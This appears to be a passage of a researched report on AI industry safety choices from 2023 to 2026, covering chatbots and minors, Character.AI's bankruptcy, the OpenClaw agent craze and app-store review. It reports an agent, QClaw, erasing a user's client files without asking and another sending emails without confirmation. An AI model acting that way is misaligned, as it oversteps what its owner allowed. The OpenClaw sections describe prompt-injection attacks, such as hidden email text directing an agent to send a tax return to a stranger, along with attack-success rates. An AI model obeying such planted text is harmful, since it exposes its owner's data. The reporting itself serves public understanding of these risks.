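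Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved them and with the fact that staff used the document as the standard for judging the chatbots' answers.

The document shows that Meta deliberately permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, which no outside test of the product could have shown. It doesn't establish why Meta wrote the rule or how often the chatbots flirted with children. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to direct those who mentioned self-harm to expert help.

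### OpenAI's plans for erotica

In an August 2025 interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman was asked to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that the company hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. He was clearly taking a dig at xAI, which had launched its Ani avatar the month before.

On 14 October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, citing a principle of treating adults like adults. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now relax the rules because it had better tools.

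Allowing adults to have erotic chats is reasonable enough, since erotic fiction is legal and adults buy plenty of it, but it is difficult to tell who is an adult. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Those minors would have had access to erotic chats.

After a rival offered a laxer product, OpenAI announced that it would follow, but it missed its December date and postponed the feature again in early March 2026. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

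### From the first lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

Lawsuits and government action pushed the other way from late 2024:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida | Sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III |
| 26 August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine, parents in California | Sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam |
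| 11 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Launched parental controls |
| 13 October | California | Enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October | Character.AI | Announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 7 January 2026 | Character.AI and Google | Agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others |
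| 20 January | OpenAI | Began to roll out age prediction |
| 23 January | Meta | Said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters |
| August | OpenAI | Launched ChatGPT for Teens |
| October | Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families | Found ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk |

Garcia alleged that her son had formed an intense emotional and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling was a warning to every company in the market, because free speech had looked like their best defence. The case was settled, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was to blame.

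The Raines' case bears more directly on competition. They allege that OpenAI brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. *The Washington Post* had already reported the one-week test in 2024, but those tests were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Longer tests of this kind would probably not have shown how the model responded to a despairing teenager over several months.

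The parents also allege that, before their son died, OpenAI twice weakened its written instructions on suicide so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about it instead of refusing. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT had no limit on conversation length like the one Microsoft gave Bing in 2023, and such a limit would have annoyed its most devoted users.

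The FTC's orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency also asked how the firms make money from engagement, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they imposed no new safeguards or fines. They still put all seven on notice at once, which a lawsuit against one firm cannot do.

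### What the new protections do

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as memory. The parent may also get an alert if there are signs of serious distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, although the parent then gets a notice. The controls are useful for families who already discuss the teenager's use of ChatGPT, but a teenager who is hiding a conversation is unlikely to agree to the link.

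OpenAI's age prediction software doesn't require a parent's involvement. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when they are active and the age of their account. Users it classifies as minors get less role-play that is sexual, romantic or violent, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI said it would default to the teenage version when in doubt, which is a stronger default than the age screen that Italy obtained in 2023.

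California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for those minors or encouraging them to have sex

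Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law's weakness is that its strictest duties apply only when the company knows a user is under 18, so a site that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that checks. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless the company could be confident the chatbots would not cause certain harms.

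Common Sense Media was not a committed opponent of OpenAI. It had supported the tougher bill and might be expected to judge any chatbot for teenagers harshly, but in January 2026 it had also joined the company in proposing a child safety measure to California's voters. Its verdict on ChatGPT for Teens is serious, especially for a product that OpenAI designed for this age group after a year of lawsuits. The verdict is a judgement about risk, and doesn't measure how many teenagers came to harm or whether they were worse off than with the ordinary ChatGPT.

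### Character.AI turns minors away

Character.AI added suicide-prevention messages when Garcia sued, a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and weekly reports for parents in March 2025. It then stopped trying to make open-ended chat, its main feature, safe for minors and decided to end their access by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit (Fortune, 2025). It also introduced age checks.

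Young people were a core part of the company's audience, and BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* noted that the change could hurt its finances. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but it raised questions about how the company would verify ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

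The ban still let minors use other features, as the Kentucky Attorney General's Office pointed out in its complaint when it sued the company in January 2026. One was Stories, in which a user sets up a scene with characters and chooses what happens. The office also alleged that the product lacked parental controls and adequate filters. Still, a story with fixed choices is much less likely than an open-ended chat to turn into a secret romance.

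Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive at the time, hoped that the decision would set a standard for the industry. Less than three months later, Meta took a similar step by announcing its suspension for teenagers. But Meta was about to stand trial in New Mexico over child safety, so it may have acted more to protect itself than to follow Character.AI. OpenAI instead built a version of its chatbot for teenagers. Character.AI's example may have changed the standard for chatbots with a persona, but not for other chatbots.

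Small imitators didn't adopt similar protections. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that many companion sites require no verifiable proof of age and often just have users tick a box. Some sites are the work of a single developer. One of these, Seewa AI, launched in March 2026 and soon had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and revenue of roughly $100 a month. A site that small has little to lose in court, and a teenager whom Character.AI has turned away can find it in minutes, though nobody knows how many have.

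### Did safety ruin Character.AI?

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The accounts don't support the conclusion that protecting teenagers is bad for business, though a rival could easily draw it from the bankruptcy.

Most of the figures come from one sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who became chief executive shortly before the filing. Koebler (2026) reported on it for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats 404 Media's numbers. A sworn declaration is better evidence than a press release, but Adams is a restructuring adviser who wasn't running the company in 2024, and he was explaining why the company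 had to be sold.

The most striking comparison is between computing costs of $13.8 million a month in 2024 and peak revenue of $5.3 million a month from all sources. Taken literally, it mixes two different years. Revenue reached its peak in August 2026, when computing had become much cheaper, and in 2024 the gap was far wider:

| Period | Average computing cost per month | Revenue in one month of the period |
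|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million in the middle of the year |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | $5.3 million in August |

The 2026 average is a total of $56.1 million divided by eight months. The middle revenue figure, about $30 million a year, comes from PYMNTS's 2025 article *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. When the article appeared, Character.AI had not yet announced its limits on minors but was already considering a sale because of its costs.

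Legal costs added to Character.AI's losses, but removing them would not have saved the company. In the first eight months of 2026 it also spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or nearly $2.5 million a month. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, while revenue in its best month was $5.3 million. Even with no other expenses, it would have lost more than $4 million that month. It lost $8 million to $9 million in August, so other expenses, including legal bills, accounted for roughly $4 million to $5 million. Koebler reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

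The commercial effect of the limits on minors is harder to estimate. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and about 12 million by the time of the declaration, a fall of 40%. Some of those who left were surely teenagers. Others may have disliked the advertisements, which began in mid-2025, or the cheaper models the company had switched to. Rijo also points out that the declaration doesn't give a date for the 12 million.

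Even if the limits caused the whole fall in users, and the missing users would have brought in as much money per person as those who stayed, August's revenue would have been about $8.8 million. That is still less than the cost of computing and staff, and serving the extra users would have increased computing costs. Teenagers probably bought fewer $9.99 subscriptions than adults did. Actual revenue rose after the limits came in, largely because monthly advertising income grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026.

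Safety mattered more when the company needed rescuing. From August 2025, its bankers approached about 28 possible buyers and investors. Many admired the product but consistently replied that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to a declaration by another banker, Adam Dunayer. Only one made a proposal, and the company couldn't use it. Investors may have found lawsuits a politer reason to give than doubts about the business, and Dunayer was trying to persuade the judge to allow a short auction. Still, the trouble started with lawsuits over alleged harm to children, not with Character.AI's limits on minors, which it announced two months after the search began.

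Character.AI had also lost the people who built it. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, thinks reports on the bankruptcy neglected this. Character.AI then stopped developing its own models, which saved money but left it with fewer advantages that competitors couldn't copy.

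Computing costs probably made Character.AI dependent on outside investors, and its weak protections for children probably helped scare them away. A lawsuit can therefore harm a start-up long before a verdict. The same threat restrains Meta, Google and OpenAI less, because Meta and Google can fund an unprofitable chatbot with advertising revenue and OpenAI has repeatedly raised new money.

### Who gets the chats

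Character.ai still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That would have lasted about seven months at its August rate of loss. But Disney had hired Anand as its chief technology officer and taken 66 of the 86 staff. Only 18 people remained to run a service for millions of users.

The sale created a new risk for the teenagers Character.AI had turned away, because the company still held their conversations. State attorneys general said it had more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that two days after the bankruptcy petition, a coalition of the attorneys general warned the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell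 Troves of Child Data* (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale in November. The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company one day old. Character.AI named the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, only because the judge insisted.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This is a real concession, made after the states objected, but it probably doesn't cover children who gave a false age unless the company's age checks have since identified them. The buyer has also promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention how many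 people the buyer will employ to do so. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

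## OpenClaw and the rush to personal agents, late 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a free program that lets an AI model operate its owner's computer. Its first name, Clawdbot, was a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week. The number of copies visible on the public internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. By mid-March, most of China's large technology companies had released their own versions.

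OpenClaw relies on an AI model that the user picks from another company. It supplies what *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) calls an "agentic harness": instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to email, calendars and messaging apps, and a memory of past work. The user can send the agent a message such as "move my dentist's appointment" and leave it to work in the background.

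According to OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and change files, use the network and, if the owner connects WhatsApp, message anyone. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it usually has the same privileges as the person who runs it. By default, its main session also runs without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. An attacker who gains control of the agent could therefore make it rewrite its own code and turn off its security features.

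### How an email can give orders

An agent's language model receives the owner's request and everything the agent fetches as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains white text on a white background telling the agent to find her tax return and send it to a stranger. A chatbot without tools could at worst write a strange summary, but an agent that can open files and send email might send the tax return. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never has to talk to the agent or break into the computer.

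*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) applies the Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading content from strangers, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things in the outside world. OpenClaw has all three by design. A confirmation prompt restricts the third by requiring a person to approve an action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it.

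The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4 followed hidden instructions in 24% of cases, or 47% when the attack was stronger. GPT-4 is an old model, but OpenClaw scored only 57% for resistance to prompt injection in a later audit. An agent that reads email all day would be at risk even with a much better score. If it resisted 99% of attacks and each was independent, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed.

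OpenClaw's guide acknowledges that prompt injection "is not solved". The project usually does not act on reports of it unless the attacker also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other barrier. This is reasonable, since no single patch would fix the problem, but it leaves the agent's owner to deal with the danger.

### What earlier agents had to ask

Large American companies had released agents with much tighter limits. OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it couldn't open files on the user's computer. It asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, and it handed back control when passwords or payment details had to be entered. It also refused to make bank transfers.

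AI browsers can give agents access to people's accounts, because the user may already be logged in. Perplexity released one, Comet, in July 2025. The next month, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could get Comet to read a login code in the user's Gmail and post it publicly.

Anthropic was more careful with Claude for Chrome, which it gave to 1,000 subscribers that August. The company blocked the agent from financial sites and required it to ask permission before publishing or buying anything. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

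OpenAI launched its browser, Atlas, in October 2025, 19 days after Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Despite the close timing, Atlas's agent launched with strict limits. It couldn't run code, download files or open other programs on the computer, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, unless the user was watching.

OpenAI and Anthropic's baseline for consumer agents was to have them confirm important actions and to keep them away from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw did neither reliably. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* finds that OpenClaw adds no new category of risk but amplifies existing ones through its lasting memory, broad permissions and user-controlled settings. Those features also made it useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* calls OpenAI's more restricted ChatGPT agent, released in July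 2025, "underwhelming". OpenClaw's developer, like Stable Diffusion's in 2022, had less to lose than larger companies and gave away capabilities they were restricting.

### China raises lobsters

Chinese users call running an OpenClaw agent "raising a lobster", after its red logo. On a Friday in early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen so that its engineers could install the program on their laptops. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) and EyeShenzhen's *'AI Lobster' craze sparks innovation — and alarm* (2026) give most of the launch dates:

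| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | Steinberger joins OpenAI and moves OpenClaw to an open-source foundation |
| 6 March | Xiaomi begins a limited test of miclaw on its phones |
| 9 March | Tencent launches WorkBuddy. Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi announce subsidies for OpenClaw projects |
| 10 March | Honor announces its Lobster Universe. China's cyber emergency team issues an alert about OpenClaw |
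| 11 March | Huawei introduces Xiaoyi Claw |
| During March | Tencent launches QClaw, Alibaba launches JVS Claw and Baidu launches DuClaw |
| 22 March | Chinese cybersecurity bodies publish guidelines for users and companies |
| Early April | OpenClaw stops asking by default before it runs commands |
| Early May | Three Chinese government agencies publish national policy on agents |
| 20 May | Alibaba releases MuleRun, a more polished agent service |

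OpenClaw almost certainly caused this wave. Many of the imitations have "Claw" in their names, and many run its code, which anyone may copy. The financial rewards came quickly. Gordon reported that Tencent's shares had risen 8.9% in a week, and those of MiniMax, a smaller AI company, 27.4%. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens as a chat. A company that sold models or cloud servers could therefore profit from the craze without charging for the agent.

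Tencent had a particular reason to hurry: its chatbot, Yuanbao, had 109 million users, while ByteDance's Doubao had 315 million. Xiaomi was more cautious and chose a staged release.

### Where each agent runs

The companies made very different choices about where to put the agent. Much of the technical detail comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*:

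| Agent | Where it runs | Who can set it up, and how |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The owner's computer or a rented server | Anyone, though it takes some technical skill |
| Tencent's WorkBuddy | The user's computer | Office workers, in about a minute |
| Tencent's QClaw | The user's computer, inside a Tencent sandbox | Anyone with WeChat, which sends it orders |
| Zhipu's AutoClaw | The user's computer | Anyone, with a one-click desktop app |
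| Alibaba's JVS Claw | The user deploys it through a phone app | Anyone with a smartphone |
| Baidu's DuClaw | An isolated cloud environment | Anyone with a web browser, with nothing to install |
| MiniMax's MaxClaw | The cloud | Anyone, in about 10 seconds |
| ByteDance's ArkClaw | The cloud | Mainly businesses |
| Moonshot's KimiClaw | The cloud, or a link to the user's own copy of OpenClaw | Users of the Kimi website |
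| Xiaomi's miclaw | Xiaomi phones | People in the limited test |

The launch coverage focused on how quickly people could install these agents and gave few details of what the agents could do without asking permission. KimiClaw had at least one filter, which blocked messages containing sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file. Keyword filters are easy to get around because an attacker can describe the same file in other words.

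When a consultant in Shanghai told QClaw to sort his files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents without asking, including reports he had written for clients, according to The Wire China. No attacker was involved, and a confirmation prompt before each deletion would probably have saved the files. QClaw's sandbox didn't prevent the loss, presumably because an agent needs permission to change files in order to organise them.

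### Doors left open

OpenClaw runs a web page that its owner can use to control it. If the program accepts connections from the whole internet, rather than only from its own computer, anyone can find the page and try to get in.

Censys found 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard then found 40,214, of which 63% were vulnerable. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice to staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, cites monitoring data that put the total above 340,000.

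These counts used different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. Censys found that most exposed installations still required a secret token before a visitor could see or do anything. But a token doesn't help much if the software has a flaw. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let a link make OpenClaw connect to an address chosen by an attacker, without asking the owner. Techzine reported that the project had fixed the known vulnerabilities on 29 January, but that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions.

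Researchers disagree about whether the default settings were to blame. Censys found that OpenClaw by default accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, while SecurityScorecard found that it accepted them from any network. According to the Shanghai notice, it was older versions that accepted connections from any network. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, as it stood in late November 2026, ordinary installations allow only local access by default, with an exception for container images, ready-made packages often used on servers.

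That exception may explain part of the disagreement. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the exposed installations it examined were on commercial hosting or cloud services. Alibaba's cloud hosted 26.4% of them and Tencent's 12.3%. Home laptops were rarely visible to the internet, so moving OpenClaw to a rented server could make it easier to attack if nobody configured the server properly.

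### Warnings and subsidies in the same week

On 10 March, China's cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" and that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control of the system. The team also warned that hidden instructions in web pages could trick the agent into revealing a device's system keys (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

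Three days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security said that the default configuration left many systems open to any outside address, with no login required for remote access. The login claim is hard to reconcile with Censys' finding that most exposed installations required a token, though the centre may have been describing older or badly configured copies. The centre also warned that OpenClaw might store chat records and passwords for other services as plain text (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

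The Ministry of State Security issued its own notice the following week. It was concerned that criminals could hijack agents to commit fraud or spread disinformation on social media, and that malicious add-ons were harder to detect than ordinary malware.

The government also restricted OpenClaw in its own offices, though accounts differ on how strictly. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report from 11 March that officials had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing it on work devices. The Wire China describes a ban on employees of these agencies and companies deploying it, and the Council on Foreign Relations mentions bans in several schools as well.

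Local governments were also offering subsidies to promote OpenClaw. On 9 March, the day before the first of these alerts, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed encouraging platforms to install it for free and offering up to 2 million yuan ($290,000) for useful code or add-ons. Gordon reports that the district also offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to companies with a single owner, and that Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for work on robotics and industry.

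Another Shenzhen district, Futian, had just announced an OpenClaw-based system to analyse residents' complaints. The developer said it had limited the system to nine core tools for security, and district rules require a named staff member to oversee it. Most home users had weaker protections.

China's central government wanted agents to be both widely used and safe. Its target is for more than 70% of companies in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to use agents by 2027. City officials gain from showing support for a national priority, but they had no comparable target for avoiding accidents. As a result, there was funding for adoption but only advice about the risks.

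The most practical advice was in the guidelines of 22 March, which said individuals should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, never on an everyday work computer, and should keep sensitive personal data away from it. About two weeks earlier, Tencent's engineers had been installing it on people's own laptops. Some people bought separate machines, and the shopping site Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales that March. But an agent with no access to personal data can't answer its owner's email, so following the advice meant giving up much of what had made OpenClaw popular.

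### Were the copies safer?

The cloud versions removed one serious risk. An attacker who takes over a DuClaw agent gets access to an isolated server at Baidu rather than the files on the user's laptop. Hosting also lets a company update every copy at once, which would have solved the problem of people running old versions. But isolation doesn't protect an email account the user has connected to the agent. Engineers at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, warned that moving OpenClaw to the cloud didn't remove the risks by itself, and that companies still needed sandboxes, private networks and logs of what the agent did.

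Unusually, safety was in firms' commercial interest here. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that an entry-level cloud server for an agent cost 50 to 200 yuan a month. Baidu or Alibaba could therefore make money by renting customers a server for OpenClaw, which kept it off their own computers. Official warnings also helped by driving many users towards Chinese versions that seemed safer.

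Wang and colleagues tested whether these versions were safer. They gave OpenClaw and five imitations 205 tasks an attacker might want done, such as mapping a network, stealing passwords or sending files elsewhere. OpenClaw carried out 19% of them. MaxClaw did slightly better at 16%, but the other four did worse, with ArkClaw at 30%, KimiClaw at 41%, AutoClaw at 50% and QClaw at 55%.

It would be easy to conclude that most copies were less safe than the original, but the agents used different AI models. OpenClaw's 19% came with GPT-5.4 mini, which refused many of the tasks, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. Some tasks were also things that an administrator does every day, such as listing network connections. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw when both ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model:

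| Type of attack | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and keys | 29% | 14% |
| Sending data out | 20% | 0% |
| Moving to other computers on a network | 8% | 67% |
| Preparing tools and accounts for an attack | 14% | 57% |

KimiClaw was better at protecting secrets and much worse at staying on its own machine. Wang and colleagues attribute the second difference to KimiClaw's looser controls and greater ability to carry out long chains of steps. The samples are small (67% appears to be 8 out of 12 tests), but they are enough to rule out a simple claim that the hosted copy was safer.

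QClaw's 80% success rate at sending data out is worrying, even though it used a different model from ByteDance's product, because Tencent designed QClaw for people with no technical skill. Tencent was behind ByteDance in chatbots and had the worse result, which fits the idea that lagging firms take more risks, but a comparison of only two companies using different models is weak evidence.

The number and kind of users changed more clearly than the software did. Early OpenClaw users were mostly developers and hobbyists, who had at least some understanding of what a terminal command could do. By March, retirees and housewives were queuing at installation events. Engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install the program on site, and one Beijing programmer's installation business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. The Shanghai notice warned that a dishonest installer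 could plant malware during installation. In mid-March, SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States.

A safer design can still lead to more incidents if the number of users grows enough. If a cloud version halved each person's yearly risk of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, but one-click installation raised the number of users from 100,000 to a million, the expected number of incidents would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year. The real rates are unknown, but a tenfold increase in users would outweigh any plausible benefit from isolation.

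### How American companies responded

OpenAI hired Steinberger, but ownership of OpenClaw went to the foundation. Sam Altman later announced that OpenAI was building a replacement for OpenClaw based on Codex, its coding agent. Altman had used OpenClaw to sort his morning email and called the experience a "magic" moment.

Anthropic had previewed its own desktop agent, Cowork, in January, shortly before OpenClaw took off. Cowork could open only the folders the user had chosen, and Anthropic said the agent would ask before taking significant actions. When OpenClaw became popular, Anthropic began charging Claude Code subscribers extra to use Claude Code with OpenClaw. It cited engineering constraints, though the fee also made a rival's agent less attractive while Anthropic was improving its own.

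The Council on Foreign Relations describes the American response as defensive, with restricted permissions, new terms of service and higher prices. The Council sees this response as a problem for adoption, but it also means the largest American companies mostly kept their baseline safety practices. Customer distrust may be one reason. In a YouGov poll, 68% of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. The security company CrowdStrike also advised organisations to treat any copy of OpenClaw on a work device as a potential security incident. Steinberger told Bloomberg that people might get fired for using OpenClaw at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones.

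OpenAI has since described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw on its own systems, using sandboxing, automatic review, separate identities for the agents and monitoring. An ordinary OpenClaw user gets far less protection by default.

Start-ups had less to lose. In August 2026, early testers complained about Instinct, an agent still open only to invited users. According to ClawBeat's *Instinct's powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, Instinct sent emails without explicit confirmation, and its terms allowed it to enter binding agreements for the user. If the summary is accurate, Instinct lacked the confirmation safeguard that Operator had offered a year and a half earlier.

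### OpenClaw's defaults move in two directions

OpenClaw tightened its rules on who may reach the agent. By May 2026 it required a login by default and created a token during set-up, even for people who used it only on their own computer. In most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves. At the end of March, the project also began blocking add-ons by default if its scanner found dangerous code, according to OpenClaw's release notes (2026).

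In early April, about three weeks after the Chinese alert, OpenClaw (2026) loosened its default rules to let the agent run commands on the owner's computer without asking. The project calls this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". It defends the setting in its security guide as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meaning that it chose the setting for convenience.

The no-prompt setting was still the default in late November, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page. Owners can instead choose a "cautious" preset that asks before running any command not on an approved list, or a mode in which an automatic reviewer allows, refuses or refers each command. Owners who know enough to look for these settings have the least need for them to be on by default.

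There is a case for the April change, since someone who sees 50 prompts a day will soon approve them without reading, and a login does more than a prompt to keep out strangers. But a login can't stop an instruction inside an email the owner asked the agent to read, and the change removed one of the few remaining barriers to that attack. There is no mention of a rival in the release notes, so it is only a guess that competition motivated the change.

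*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), published in October, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 confirmed reports of security problems on OpenClaw's GitHub page. It found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, concentrated in areas such as access control and leaks of sensitive data. It recommends building protections into the agent instead of leaving them as advice to users, nearly the opposite of what OpenClaw did with command approvals.

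### Rules so far

China moved from warnings to national policy in two months. In early May 2026, its internet regulator, main economic planning agency and industry ministry issued joint "implementation opinions" on agents. The document encourages safe deployment and describes 19 uses for agents across different sectors. Such opinions set policy but don't usually carry their own penalties. Industry groups have also published guidance for finance and manufacturing, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, has started work on standards.

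The Wire China reported in March that officials were drafting a security framework for agents and might also require each agent to have an ID traceable to its owner. An ID would help decide who pays when an agent causes harm, but it wouldn't prevent the harm. The nonbinding guidelines from that month, which advised companies to keep a human in charge of high-risk actions, came closer to dealing with permissions. OpenClaw switched to its no-prompt default less than two weeks later.

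Singapore also chose advice over a ban. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued on 28 May, acknowledges that agents bring "real productivity benefits" and refers organisations to an official case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. Like the Chinese guidelines, it leaves safe configuration to whoever installs the program.

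## App stores and add-on stores as gatekeepers, 2023 to 2026

Most people get phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and ChatGPT and OpenClaw each have a main store for add-ons. A store's owner can set minimum safeguards for thousands of developers at once. The owner can review a product before listing it, limit the data and functions it may use, set an age rating, and remove it if it breaks the rules.

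Store rules can solve the same collective action problem as laws, and a store can remove an app within hours because it doesn't need a court order. But the store's owner is a business that usually takes a share of sales.

A new store also has reason to review lightly because users won't visit an empty store and every check puts off some developers. Proper review also gets expensive quickly if the product is a hit. Snyk (2026), a security company, found that submissions of new add-ons for agents such as OpenClaw rose from under 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken about three full-time reviewers in January and 31 in February.

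### ChatGPT's first two stores

OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023, less than four months after it released ChatGPT. A plugin connected the chatbot to an outside service such as Expedia or Instacart. OpenAI began with about a dozen partners and a waitlist, reviewed plugins before listing them, and opened the store to all paying subscribers in May.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, it said its own testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT use a second plugin to read the user's email. Both plugins worked as intended, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024 in favour of custom GPTs.

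A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files, which a subscriber could make without writing code. When the GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, OpenAI said people had made more than 3 million GPTs, though many were private. OpenAI used both human and automated review, and users could report GPTs that broke the rules.

Those rules banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. Within about a day, Quartz searched the store for "girlfriend" and found at least eight. In March TechCrunch found GPTs that offered art in the style of Disney and Marvel, and others advertised as able to get essays past AI-writing detectors. None of these GPTs were well hidden, and OpenAI could have found the girlfriend GPTs with the same search Quartz used.

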